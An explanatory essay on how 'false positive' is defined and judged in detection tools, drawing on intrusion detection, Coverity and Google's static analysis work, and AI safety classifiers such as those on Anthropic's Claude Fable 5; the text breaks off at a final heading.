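# Who decides what counts as a false positive in AI safety detection tools

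## What a false positive is and why the label needs a judge

A false positive is a warning from a detection tool about something that turns out to be harmless. Doctors and statisticians have long used the term, and it now matters wherever software does the first check. Code checkers warn programmers about possible bugs. Security software raises alarms about activity on a company's network, social media platforms take down posts automatically, and AI companies run classifiers, which are small automated systems that screen user requests and model outputs. Any warning, alarm, block or report of this kind is a flag.

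A detection tool cannot determine whether its own flag was a mistake, so another person, group or procedure, the adjudicator, has to decide. Formal definitions tend to leave the adjudicator out. *False Positive*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists five definitions from the institute's own publications. One describes an alert that "incorrectly indicates that a vulnerability is present", and another describes the classification of benign activity as malicious. None of the five specifies who decides what is incorrect or benign.

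A pregnancy test's false positives can be defined without naming a judge, because it eventually becomes clear whether the person was pregnant. But when a safety tool flags a question to an AI model about how a virus spreads, the person who asked knows what she wanted, the company has a written rule, and a biologist might disagree with both. The number of mistakes therefore depends on whose verdict is counted.

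### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose for now that nobody disputes the verdicts. A tool that answers yes or no can then be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In an invented example, a company runs a tool over 1,000,000 requests to an AI model, of which 100 are harmful. The tool flags 95 of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
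| Flagged | 95 (true positives) | about 5,000 (false positives) | about 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives, or misses) | about 994,900 (true negatives) | about 994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Write TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts. The rates that matter are:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the tool flags. For the invented tool this is 5,000 / 999,900, or 0.5%.
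- False discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP), the share of flags that are mistakes: 5,000 / 5,095, or 98%.
- Miss rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of harmful items that the tool lets through: 5 / 100, or 5%. The other 95% is the detection rate.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all items, which is how common the harmful thing is: 0.01%.

The tool flags only 0.5% of harmless requests, yet more than 98% of its flags are wrong. Practitioners often call both figures "the false positive rate".

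Researchers also define the "false alarm rate" inconsistently. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected published formulas for it from work on intrusion detection, meaning software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Some papers divided false alarms by harmless events, and one divided them by all alarms. Three divided missed attacks by all attacks, which is a miss rate. Erbacher also found a survey that compared figures computed by different formulas as if they measured the same quantity.

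### Why rare harm swamps a good tool

The gap between 0.5% and 98% comes from the base rate. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to one, so a tiny fraction of the harmless pile is still much bigger than nearly all of the harmful pile. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

share of flags that are correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

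In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how many alarms would be real at a small computer installation. He assumed a million log records a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a tool that catches every break-in needs a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. That share depends much more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. If the tool catches only 70% of break-ins, the share falls from 66% to 58%. If instead the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%.

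Test sets can hide all this. On a set split evenly between harmful and harmless messages, 99.5% of the invented tool's flags would be correct. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety tool on such sets in English, Ukrainian and the mixed speech called Surzhyk. It cautions that they reveal little about how many wrong flags a moderator will see when harm is rare, and therefore also recalculates its results for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful.

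The false positive rate can also change from place to place, even though its formula does not include the base rate. Harmless activity looks different in different organisations, and routine maintenance can resemble an attack. NIST (2003) warned that an intrusion detector may have a different false positive rate on every network, and that there is no standard network on which to measure it.

Many tools give each item a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. Engineers plot the detection rate against the false positive rate across thresholds (the ROC curve) and choose an acceptable point. Some tools have no threshold to adjust. McHugh (2000) points out in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that a program that searches for an exact string either finds it or does not. Where there is a threshold, setting it means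 choosing which errors to accept, and this presupposes that someone has already sorted the items into harmful and harmless.

### Five per cent of what?

Suppose a company announces "5% false positives" for the same million requests. If it divided false flags by harmless requests, the tool made about 50,000 mistakes. If it divided false flags by all flags, and the tool caught 95 harmful requests, the tool made five mistakes. If the company meant that the tool flagged 5% of all requests, there were 50,000 flags, and the figure doesn't show how many were wrong. If it meant that 5% of sessions were flagged, with ten requests to a session, 5,000 sessions contained at least one flag, right or wrong.

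The share of sessions flagged also depends on how the flags are spread. The invented tool flags about 0.5% of requests. If sessions have ten requests each and every flag falls in a different session, 5% of sessions contain a flag. If the flags arrive in clusters of five, each within a single session, 1% do.

An example of this confusion followed the release of Claude Fable 5. Its developer, Anthropic, announced in June 2026 that the model's safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". That figure counts every session with a flag, whether the flag was correct or mistaken. On 11 June, *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted a security executive, Varin Khera, as saying that Anthropic had reported "a roughly 5% false-positive rate". Calculating a false-positive rate from Anthropic's figure would require knowing how long sessions are, how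 flags cluster and how many of them were wrong. Khera added that the safeguards had blocked legitimate security prompts far more often in his own firm's tests. That is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because the average over all users can be low even if people who ask about software vulnerabilities all day trigger the safeguards often.

McHugh argued that false alarms should be divided by the number of decisions the tool makes. A program that inspects single packets of network data decides once per packet, while one that follows a whole connection decides once per connection, so scoring both by connection will bias the result. He was criticising an evaluation by Lincoln Laboratory that had reported false alarms per day. That figure depends on how fast the data arrives, so on realistic traffic it might have been ten to a hundred times higher with the same tools. McHugh traced the per-unit-time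 measure to speech recognition in the 1970s. A founder of one of the companies involved told him that the measure was a model of the user, because a military customer had believed operators could cope with alarms only up to a certain average rate.

Counting false positives requires a rule for what counts as a flag. *SITO* counts a message as flagged only when the tool recommends that somebody act, for instance by reviewing or blocking it. If the tool only records the message, it counts as unflagged.

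### The same flags under a different rule

The invented example has so far assumed that nobody disputes the verdicts. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the 5,000 false positives concern dual-use work, meaning work that can serve defence or attack, or lead to a cure or a weapon. The company that operates the tool reviews them and decides that it wants such work blocked, so those 2,000 flags are now correct. Correct flags rise from 95 to 2,095 out of 5,095, or from under 2% to about 41%, and the false positive rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.3%, even though the tool and the requests it flagged are the same.

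The miss rate also has to change. If the goal is to block dual-use work, every dual-use request that passed without a flag is a miss. Suppose the million requests included 10,000 dual-use ones. The tool flagged 2,000 of them and missed 8,000. Adding the original five misses gives 8,005 among the 10,100 requests that should have been flagged, so the miss rate rises from 5% to 79%. If the 2,000 flagged requests were the only dual-use ones, the miss rate would instead fall to 0.2%. The operator can't tell from the flags alone which case is true, so someone has to review the requests that the tool let pass.

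In July 2026 Anthropic sorted security requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It put penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, under "high-risk dual use". The company acknowledged that this is everyday work for security professionals, but said it expected to block such requests until it could better confirm who was making them. A tester with a signed contract will call that block a false positive, though it is a correct flag under the company's rule.

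### Three questions behind one label

The tester and the company are answering different questions, and at least three are in play when somebody calls a flag false:

- Did the tool detect what its makers built it to detect?
- Was the thing harmful?
- Was the flag worth the recipient's time?

An example from network security shows the difference between the first two. Attackers who get into a company's network often list the accounts in its central directory, but administrators also do this for ordinary reasons, so a rule that fires on every such listing will fire on them too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Revisiting the Idea of the "False Positive"* argues that the detection has then worked as designed, and that the fault lies in its underlying hypothesis that the activity is closely associated with malice. This distinction matters in practice because an engineer who looks for a bug in the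 rule will not find one. Some security analysts call correct alarms about legitimate activity "benign triggers" or "benign positives" rather than false positives. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners and concluded that the term "false positive" was broad and vague; one interviewee said that it depends on how you perceive one.

A warning can be accurate, concern a real fault and still be useless to the person who gets it. Google uses the term "effective false positive" for any code warning after which the programmer took no positive action, even if the warning was accurate. Whether a warning is useful also depends on the setting. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, a proposal for testing defences against impersonation on calls, want each deployment to define for itself what an unnecessary intervention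 is. An extra identity check may be fine before a large bank transfer but intolerable on a routine call.

One company can switch between these questions without much notice. Writing about the later model Fable 5.1, Anthropic described false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which makes the operator's intention the standard. In its July post, it had referred to "genuinely benign prompts being blocked", which is a claim about harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) applied the term to very low-risk requests inside the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests. The company blocks that band on purpose, so those blocks are not mistakes by the standard of intention.

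### Who answers, and what each of them pays

Software developers lose time reading a code checker's false positives. The harm from a missed bug often comes later and may affect someone else. According to *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022), very roughly 20% of the warnings from tools that examine code without running it are false, but technically correct warnings that nobody cares about usually outnumber them. The owner of the code can dismiss an irrelevant warning quickly, while a colleague who does not know the code takes longer.

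Both kinds of error burden security teams, and false positives can create an unmanageable amount of work. Erbacher considered a network that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day and a tool that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets. If each analyst handled twelve alarms an hour, checking the false ones would take about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Teams can also pass this work on to their customers. An engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts who monitor other companies' networks are mostly afraid to hold an alarm back, so they send a great many to the customer to be safe.

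A false positive annoys an AI company's customer and may drive them away, while a miss may mean that the company's model helped someone attack a hospital. Much of the harm from a miss falls on people who never dealt with the company, but the company still gets the blame. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it adapted its classifiers to new threats, and that it was working to reduce them.

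Safety evaluators, who test models and safeguards inside the companies or at independent institutes, usually decide the correct labels before the tool runs. Neither kind of error harms them much directly, but their test loses value if their labels don't match what people outside it would call harmful. Regulators face public anger over a disaster that a tool missed, while the firms and users they regulate bear most of the burden of excessive flags. Users are harmed immediately when a tool blocks their request or removes their post. Victims of a missed attack are affected too, but they rarely see the flags and almost never get to judge them.

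### Alert fatigue

People who receive many flags they consider useless begin to pay less attention to all of them and to trust the tool less. This is called alert fatigue, and it can lead them to ignore a real alarm. Axelsson, drawing on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, expected most people to stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false, although he noted that nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection. In 2013 attackers planted malware on the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' card data. A new $1.6 million detection tool caught it, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that scepticism about the tool's alarms may have been the reason, which is plausible but not established.

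When people stop reading a tool's alerts, its maker can build a better detector, raise the threshold for flagging, or change what it counts as a mistake. The claim at issue is that alert fatigue pushes toolmakers to change what they count as a mistake, so that "false positive" increasingly means "a flag the recipient did not want," until recipients accept the definition. If the claim is right, definitions should change after recipients complain, and in the way recipients want, even where the unwanted flags were correct. An operator that hears the complaints but keeps blocking dual-use work and calling those blocks correct would be evidence against the claim.

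## Coverity: when customers call a correct warning false

Coverity is a leading commercial tool for static analysis, which finds bugs by examining a program's source code without running it. A group of Stanford researchers turned it into a business in 2002. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block, Chelf and colleagues, 2010) describes lessons from selling the tool to about 700 customers. Some customers rejected correct warnings, and the company stopped looking for certain kinds of bug because users misread the reports.

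### Why code checkers make both kinds of error

Each check in a static analysis tool looks for violations of a rule. For example, a program that acquires a lock, which gives it exclusive use of some shared data, must later release it. The tool follows the possible paths through the code and reports any path on which the program acquires a lock without releasing it.

Some of those routes can never happen. Suppose a function takes the lock only if a certain setting is on, and later releases it only if the same setting is on. A tool that treats the two tests as unrelated will check a route where the setting is on at the first test and off at the second, and will report a bug that the program can't produce.

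A more careful tool can rule out that route, but no tool can rule out every impossible route in every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, and the same limit applies to whether a program takes a given route. Toolmakers also need results overnight on millions of lines of code, so they take shortcuts. Coverity ignored kinds of code that led to many false reports, and in extreme cases skipped whole functions or files, missing any bugs in them. According to *Deploying Static Analysis*, Coverity's analysis architect estimated in 2011 that the tool probably found less than 20% of the bugs present. This figure is a guess, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a large program.

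### The customer holds the verdict

Most customers ran Coverity every night. The reports went into a database, where the customer's programmers labelled each one a true error or a false positive. The tool reapplied those labels on later runs, so a wrong label could last for years. Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams (2019), in *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?*, describe a later version with finer labels. "False Positive" means the tool was wrong, and "Intentional" means the alert is correct but the programmer wrote the code that way on purpose. An "Intentional" alert is much like a security analyst's benign positive. Coverity stops reporting an alert once it has either label.

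Bessey and colleagues say that problems easily arise when more than 30% of reports are false positives. People then ignore the tool, and real bugs get lost among the false reports. Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its "stable" checks. When it had to choose, it typically preferred producing fewer false positives to finding more bugs.

These percentages are shares of reports, so they are false discovery rates. The article presents them as drawn from experience and doesn't identify who judged the reports. This is a serious gap because the company and its customers often disagreed about which reports were false.

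### How a true bug becomes a false positive

The disagreements came out in trial meetings, where Coverity's staff showed prospective customers what the tool had found in their code. In one meeting, the tool had flagged the body of a loop as code that could never run. The programmer called this a false positive, claiming that a loop always executes at least once, though many loops don't. Another programmer defended code that wrote just past the end of an array by saying that the C language standard allowed it. The standard lets a program calculate that address, but not write to it.

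A third customer's program freed a piece of memory and then kept using it. The programmer said this was fine because the program had requested no new memory in between. Bessey and colleagues had met the same kind of bug in a Microsoft compiler, where it normally caused no trouble because the old contents were still in place. The compiler failed when they ran it inside a debugger, which overwrites freed memory with garbage.

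These examples come from the seller, which had an interest in believing its own warnings, and the article does not report how often customers were wrong. But in *Deploying Static Analysis*, the practitioner Flash Sheridan reports the same problem and calls such verdicts "false false positives". He advises new users that when they disagree with a tool, they will usually be wrong.

Bessey and colleagues describe a vicious cycle, which can run as follows:

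1. The tool reports a real but complicated bug, for instance one that depends on a long chain of function calls.
2. The programmer cannot follow the explanation and labels the report false.
3. The tool now looks less reliable, so the programmer trusts it less.
4. The programmer spends less effort on the next complicated report and is quicker to call it false.
5. Trust falls again, and real bugs stay in the code.

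The tool's mistakes can start this cycle, but Coverity also saw correct warnings start it. Its founders had expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but the cycle changed their minds. Even if a tool was never wrong, users who could not understand it would still call some of its warnings false positives.

Suppose a tool produces 100 reports, of which 85 identify real bugs and 15 are mistakes. Customers misread 20 of the correct reports and label them false too, so they consider 35% of the reports false. The company then drops the checks that produced those 20 reports. Customers now reject 15 of the remaining 80 reports, or 19%, which is within Coverity's target. But mistakes have risen from 15% to 19% of the tool's reports, and it misses 20 real bugs that it used to find.

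### Why the company gave way

Coverity usually sent a salesperson and an engineer to a prospective customer. They ran the tool on code they had never seen and presented the results soon afterwards, often the same day, so they had no time to pick out the best reports. If the first few reports were false positives (the article suggests three), people tended to dismiss the tool. Disputing their verdicts made things worse: "Arguing reliably kills sales." The company preferred a large audience because it was more likely to include a respected colleague who would recognise the bug.

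An expensive tool also needs a champion with enough power inside the customer's organisation to push for it. Champions often have at least one enemy there, who can use a false positive against them if it is silly enough to become a joke. Coverity therefore worried about how embarrassing false positives were as well as how many there were.

Even correct new warnings could anger a customer. At one company, the tool found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed about 1,200 of them. After an upgrade, it reported 3,600. The manager was furious, partly because the new total seemed to wipe out his team's work and partly because the old version had missed so much. Coverity tried to keep the set of reported errors from changing by more than 5% per release, which ruled out many ways of improving the analysis.

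Customers rarely complained about bugs the tool missed, because they rarely knew about them. But some planted bugs in their own code to test the tool, and others checked whether it could find a bug that had recently hurt them. Customers also objected when an upgrade stopped reporting errors they had already inspected. The company therefore had some reason to avoid misses, but mainly the ones customers could notice.

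### The checks that Coverity dropped

Bessey and colleagues say they "completely abandoned" some analyses that might produce hard-to-understand reports. For many years they also gave up on checks for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. They dropped these checks because the errors were too difficult to explain to many users, even though they were not too difficult to find. To confirm a report based on complicated analysis, users have to repeat the analysis in their heads.

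Analysis that suppresses false positives has no such limit, because users never see it. This part of Coverity became far more sophisticated than in the original research tool. But in some ways the commercial product fell behind the research tool in what it could report.

This partly supports the claim that alert fatigue changes what toolmakers count as a mistake. Users misread the reports, and the company changed what its tool reported to suit them. But the founders kept their definition of a false positive. They still called the rejected warnings true errors, and they sent staff to trials partly to teach customers to recognise such errors.

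### What Linux programmers did with the reports

*Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* (Guo and Engler, 2009) covers how programmers handled 2,125 Coverity reports on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, from scans between February 2006 and December 2007. Engler was also one of the people behind Coverity, so the study is not independent of the company. Programmers triaged 61% of the reports, meaning they examined each one and marked it as a true bug, a false positive or unsure.

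The type of check was the best predictor of whether anyone would examine a report. The three checks with the highest false positive rates, by the programmers' own labels, were also the ones whose reports were examined least often. For the two worst, programmers examined 72% of the reports in the first scan but only 37% and 41% in later ones. Similarly, within a file, programmers examined 67% of the reports in the next scan after marking one as a true bug, 56% after marking one as a false positive, and 50% after examining none.

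This fits the cycle of distrust, but nobody rechecked the labels, so a check with a high false positive rate may have been inaccurate or merely hard to follow. One of the two worst checks looked for programs that use memory or other resources after releasing them, the kind of error a customer had dismissed in a Coverity trial. One programmer admitted skipping reports that looked like false positives without knowing the code well enough to be sure.

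The records also show that programmers marked about a third of the reports they examined within a year as true bugs, but confirmed and fixed only 8% of all the reports they examined. Many of the confirmed bugs would therefore be "effective false positives" in Google's sense. Guo and Engler suggest that some programmers may have left errors in place on purpose, to mark code that needed a proper audit. No policy required programmers to fix bugs, and a company that did require it might see different results.

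### What programmers say they will tolerate

The interviews in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) help explain why people stop using these tools. The 20 participants were 16 professionals at one large company and four graduate students with industry experience. Fourteen complained about the tools' output, such as false positives or too many warnings. Nineteen said that many tools did not explain well enough what the problem was, why it mattered or what to do about it. Some thought that false positives would be less of a burden if the tools presented their results better. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their introductions may have hinted at the answers they expected. Still, more participants complained about poor explanations than about bad output, and the cycle that Coverity's founders describe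 starts with a user who is confused by a warning.

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, sent a survey to 2,000 randomly chosen developers at Microsoft and received 375 replies. They asked what share of a tool's results could be false positives before it became intolerable:

| False positives as a share of results | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|
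| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

Coverity's target of just under 20% false positives would have satisfied only about a quarter of these developers. Christakis and Bird advise toolmakers to aim for no more than 15–20%, although more than half of their respondents would not accept even 15%.

Developers' answers about missed bugs depended on how the question was asked. When they ranked what annoyed them about the tools, they put false positives near the top and missed bugs near the bottom. When they had to choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false positives even if the tool missed some real issues, and 50.7% preferred to find more real issues. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to what users would choose, probably because people are annoyed by the mistakes they see. In *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) studied how industry users view security-testing tools. The paper's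 full title includes the phrase "that one is going to kill you", which refers to a miss.

Christakis and Bird also classified 256 incidents at Microsoft services in early 2016, each serious enough to need an on-call engineer. Reliability errors accounted for 65% of them, yet developers ranked reliability ninth among 13 kinds of problem they wanted tools to detect. They may have ranked it low because they doubted that tools could help. Only 30% thought a tool could have caught the reliability errors they encountered. Even so, a toolmaker who followed their ranking would give low priority to the most common cause of serious incidents.

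People sometimes check a warning before dismissing it. In *Challenges with Responding to Static Analysis Tool Alerts*, Imtiaz, Rahman and colleagues (2019) analysed 280 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The most common question was how to ignore or filter alerts, followed by how to confirm a suspected false positive.

### Newer reviews and their definitions

False positives are still the leading complaint. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on static analysis for security. More than two thirds mentioned false positives as a problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common problem. These counts show how often researchers raise the problem, not how many warnings are wrong.

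They define a false positive as a warning about code in which "there is no real vulnerability present". Like NIST's definitions, this doesn't specify who decides. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (Wadhams, 2024), a master's thesis that includes the same review, starts from a similar definition, but its next sentence describes a developer who investigates the warning and finds that "it does not apply to their project". This changes the standard from what is in the code to what the developer considers relevant. A vulnerability can be real without mattering to a project, for example if it is in a feature that the product never uses.

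Other researchers openly use the broader meaning. *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (2022) uses "false alarms" for both spurious warnings and warnings that developers do not act on. Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams describe the "actionability rate" as the rate of true positives, and they count an alert as actionable if developers changed the code to fix it. In the five open-source projects they studied, between 27.4% and 49.5% of Coverity's alerts were actionable. Taken literally, their definition would make more than half of the alerts in every project false positives, including correct alerts about intentional code and about bugs that nobody had fixed yet.

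Few researchers measure accuracy in the stricter sense. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static security analysers, found 182 papers that demonstrated a tool by counting the vulnerabilities it detected. Only 43 reported what share of the tool's warnings were correct, 39 reported what share of the vulnerabilities the tool found, and nine reported a false positive rate. The survey suggests that the test programs often lack a reliable list of their vulnerabilities.

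### A report nobody understands fixes nothing

There is a good argument for letting users decide. A correct report helps only if someone understands it and repairs the code, so Coverity's customers may have lost few repairs when it dropped a check that nobody could follow. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, makes a similar case for judging a rule by how often programmers change their code in response, since industrial code comes with no list of correct answers. If people often ignore a rule's warnings, the rule is either producing many false alarms or giving advice they cannot act on, and either way it wastes their time.

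Programmers also have information that the tool lacks. In the Linux records, a veteran programmer marked a report on a network driver as a true bug. A day later, after reading the code that called the driver, the programmer changed the label to false positive because the suspect lines ran only on 64-bit systems, where they were safe. Some correct warnings are better left alone. Bessey and colleagues think it is reasonable not to touch code that has been stable for years, since any repair might break it, and Sheridan has found new mistakes in code that programmers had changed to silence an earlier warning.

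How many false positives a tool should risk also depends on who reads its reports. SonarSource's *Why we prefer reasonable false negatives to raising false positives* says that most security tools serve auditors, whose job is to sort through anything suspicious. The company sells to developers, who have little patience for that, so it accepts what it calls "reasonable" misses. Black Duck, which now sells Coverity, tells buyers that false positives are "simply incompatible with the pace of modern software development".

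User verdicts therefore measure whether a report was useful to the person who received it. They don't show whether a rejected report was wrong or just badly explained. Fixing a wrong report requires better analysis, whereas a badly explained one needs the clearer explanation that nearly everyone in Johnson's interviews wanted. Dropping the check improves the false positive figure in either case, and is probably the cheapest option for a company whose customers judge it by that figure.

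The harm from that choice is unknown, because these studies mostly record opinions, labels and repairs, and none of them counts the bugs missed as a result. To measure it, independent experts would have to re-examine a random sample of the reports that customers called false. Researchers would also have to run the abandoned checks on old code and see how many of the bugs they find later caused failures.

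## Google: a warning is false if the programmer does not act on it

Coverity's founders continued to call a warning correct after a customer had rejected it, whereas Google let the programmer decide. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* calls any warning that prompts no positive action an "effective false positive", even if the warning is accurate.

The definition has two surprising consequences:

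- A wrong warning is not an effective false positive if it leads the programmer to tidy up the code. One Google check looks at calls to a method named "contains" on a hash table, which stores values under keys. The method searches the values, and programmers who use it often meant to search the keys. A programmer who did mean the values has received a wrong warning, but may still switch to the clearer name "containsValue". Google counts that as a success.
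- A warning about a real fault is an effective false positive if the programmer does not understand it and therefore does nothing.

Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues write in *Tricorder* (2015) that the people who write a tool's checks consider a false positive to be an incorrect report, while developers consider it to be "any report that they did not want to see". They side with the developers, because developers decide whether anyone uses the tool.

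### One set of warnings, 1% or 90% false

Google's engineers doubted the ordinary "false positive" label years before they replaced it. In 2006 they began running FindBugs, a free tool by William Pugh and David Hovemeyer that looks for common mistakes in Java programs. Many of its warnings were true but didn't matter. For example, some code triggered an error on purpose, and some faults only put the wrong kind of slash in a log message.

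Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues asked in *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software* (2007) whether such warnings should count as false positives. Published work was little help. One earlier paper had counted a warning as false unless the developer thought the fault could cause significant misbehaviour, but it didn't make this clear, and Ayewah and colleagues had to contact its authors to confirm it.

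They then sorted 379 FindBugs warnings about Sun's Java 6 software by hand. FindBugs had misread the code in five cases. Another 160 warnings described something that could not happen or would have little or no effect, 176 described faults that seemed to have some effect, and 38 described faults likely to have a substantial one. The false share depends on where one draws the line:

| A warning is false if... | False warnings | Share of 379 |
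|---|---|---|
| FindBugs misread the code | 5 | 1% |
| the fault is impossible or has little or no effect | 165 | 44% |
| the fault is unlikely to have a substantial effect | 341 | 90% |

The same paper reports on 1,127 warnings about Google's own code. Reviewers judged 193 of them impossible and 127 trivial. Programmers fixed 518 of the others and left 289 open. The share of false warnings is 17% if only the impossible ones count as false, 28% if the trivial ones count too, and 54% if every warning that nobody fixed counts.

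The last of these figures depends partly on the age of the code. The faults that programmers fixed had been there for five months on average, and the ones they left open had been there for nine. Ayewah and colleagues suggest several reasons, none of which makes a warning less accurate: old code may be due for replacement, its author may have moved to another project, and people trust code that has run for a long time.

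### Three failed deployments of FindBugs

In 2006 a small Google team set FindBugs to run every night over the company's code and put the results on a web dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard because it was outside their normal work and new warnings were hard to tell from old ones.

The team then began to sort the new warnings itself and file bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers joined a "Fixit" week devoted to FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings. Of those reviewed, 1,746 led to a bug report and 640 to a fix.

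If a warning is a false positive whenever the reviewer didn't think it worth a bug report, 2,208 of the 3,954 warnings were false, or 56%. Counting every warning as false unless somebody fixed the code raises the number to 3,314, or 84%. The difference comes from at least 1,106 warnings that an engineer thought worth reporting but nobody fixed.

Neither figure measures how often FindBugs was wrong. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the week showed that many of the warnings were about actual bugs, but that a significant fraction of these bugs were not important enough to fix. It also showed that sorting warnings by hand would not work at Google's scale.

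The last attempt put FindBugs into code review, where a colleague has to approve a change before it enters the company's codebase. The tool ran on each proposed change and posted its warnings as comments. Programmers could hide warnings that they considered false or that FindBugs had given a lower confidence rating. This made the results inconsistent, because two people working on the same change could see different lists. FindBugs also sometimes presented old warnings as new. Google ended this in 2011, when it replaced its code review software. By then, programmers had lost confidence in the tool because of its effective false positives. By 2014 only 35 developers at Google still ran FindBugs, 20 of them just once. Google had also tried Coverity, which largely fell out of use too.

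This history fits the claim that alert fatigue changes definitions. Programmers ignored the warnings, and the people who built the next tool adopted the programmers' standard. But they did so openly, and readers can at least tell from the word "effective" that the figure does not measure accuracy.

### Two buttons and a 10% limit

Tricorder, the system that followed these attempts, also shows its warnings during code review. By default, it shows most of them only on lines that the programmer has just changed. The reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the programmer to deal with a warning. Either of them can click "Not useful" and then file a bug report against the check. Many warnings come with a correction that the programmer can apply with a click.

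Sadowski and colleagues give the formula by which Google judged each analyser, meaning a program that plugs into Tricorder and produces one family of warnings:

not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)

An analyser with a rate of 10% or more went on probation, and its author had to show progress. Above 25%, the Tricorder team could switch it off at once. According to a footnote in the later Google article, its first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", and the limit seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies.

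The team has rarely disabled an analyser permanently. More often it has switched one off while the author removed the noisiest parts. An analyser that checks the comments documenting Java code was on probation at the start of 2014, and its author reduced the rate to below 10%. Then a new bug caused a sharp rise in complaints. The author used the clicks and bug reports to trace the bug, and released a fix nine weeks after it appeared.

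Complaints of this kind can expose real mistakes, provided people can't quietly avoid the warnings. Google's code review software once let programmers hide the results of particular style checkers. When the Tricorder team removed those settings, complaints came in immediately. According to a later book chapter from Google, the team asked people what was annoying them and learned of faults it hadn't known about while programmers could hide the results. The C++ checker was also running on files in another language, Objective-C, where its results were wrong. The HTML checker was so rarely right that the team disabled it.

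Google sets a stricter standard for checks in the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. A failed check there stops the build until the programmer deals with it. Each check must be easy to understand and fix, concern correctness rather than style, and produce no effective false positives. Before turning on a check, the team fixes every existing instance of the problem in the company's code. Google shows only compiler errors for Java and C++ because it found that developers ignored warnings.

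The definition by action does not work for compiler errors. A programmer has to act on any error that stops the build, so even a wrong error would not count as a false positive. The engineers instead say that the check "should never stop the build for correct code". This standard is about the code, so someone other than the programmer can apply it.

When developers see a warning also affects how they judge it. Google surveyed developers who had just hit a compiler error, and others who had been sent a fix for the same kind of problem in code already checked in. The first group considered 74% of the issues real problems, and the second only 21%. Google's explanation is that tests and reviews had already removed the worst cases from the older code. If so, the two groups were judging different faults, and a check can have a high false positive rate just because it runs late.

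### What the clicks leave out

In January 2018 Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 code changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, programmers applied about 3,000 automatic corrections, and "Not useful" received 250 clicks. "Not useful" made up about 4.8% of clicks on the two main buttons, or 3% if the automatic corrections are added to the total. Google puts the overall effective false positive rate "just below 5%", which suggests that it counted only the button clicks.

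But the definition covers every warning that a programmer saw and did nothing about, and most people who ignore a warning don't click on anything. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge this and point out an error in the other direction, because many developers fix a problem before the reviewer sees it or correct it in their own editor, and neither is recorded as a click.

Suppose Tricorder shows 1,000 warnings. Reviewers ask for a fix on 95, someone marks five as not useful, and the other 900 get no click. Judged by the 100 clicks alone, the false positive rate is 5%. If programmers fixed 600 of the 900 and ignored 300, the effective false positive rate is about 31%. If they ignored all 900, it is about 91%.

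We can't tell from Google's published numbers which case is closer to the truth. In the period that Sadowski and colleagues measured, Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day, with 716 clicks on "Please fix" and 48 on "Not useful", so fewer than 1% of findings got either click. Most findings never appeared in a review because they concerned unchanged lines, and the team could not measure how many of the rest anyone had looked at. The 10% limit is therefore a limit on complaints, and it works well for that purpose. Sadowski and colleagues describe the clicks as a good signal of "developer annoyance".

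### When every complaint was wrong

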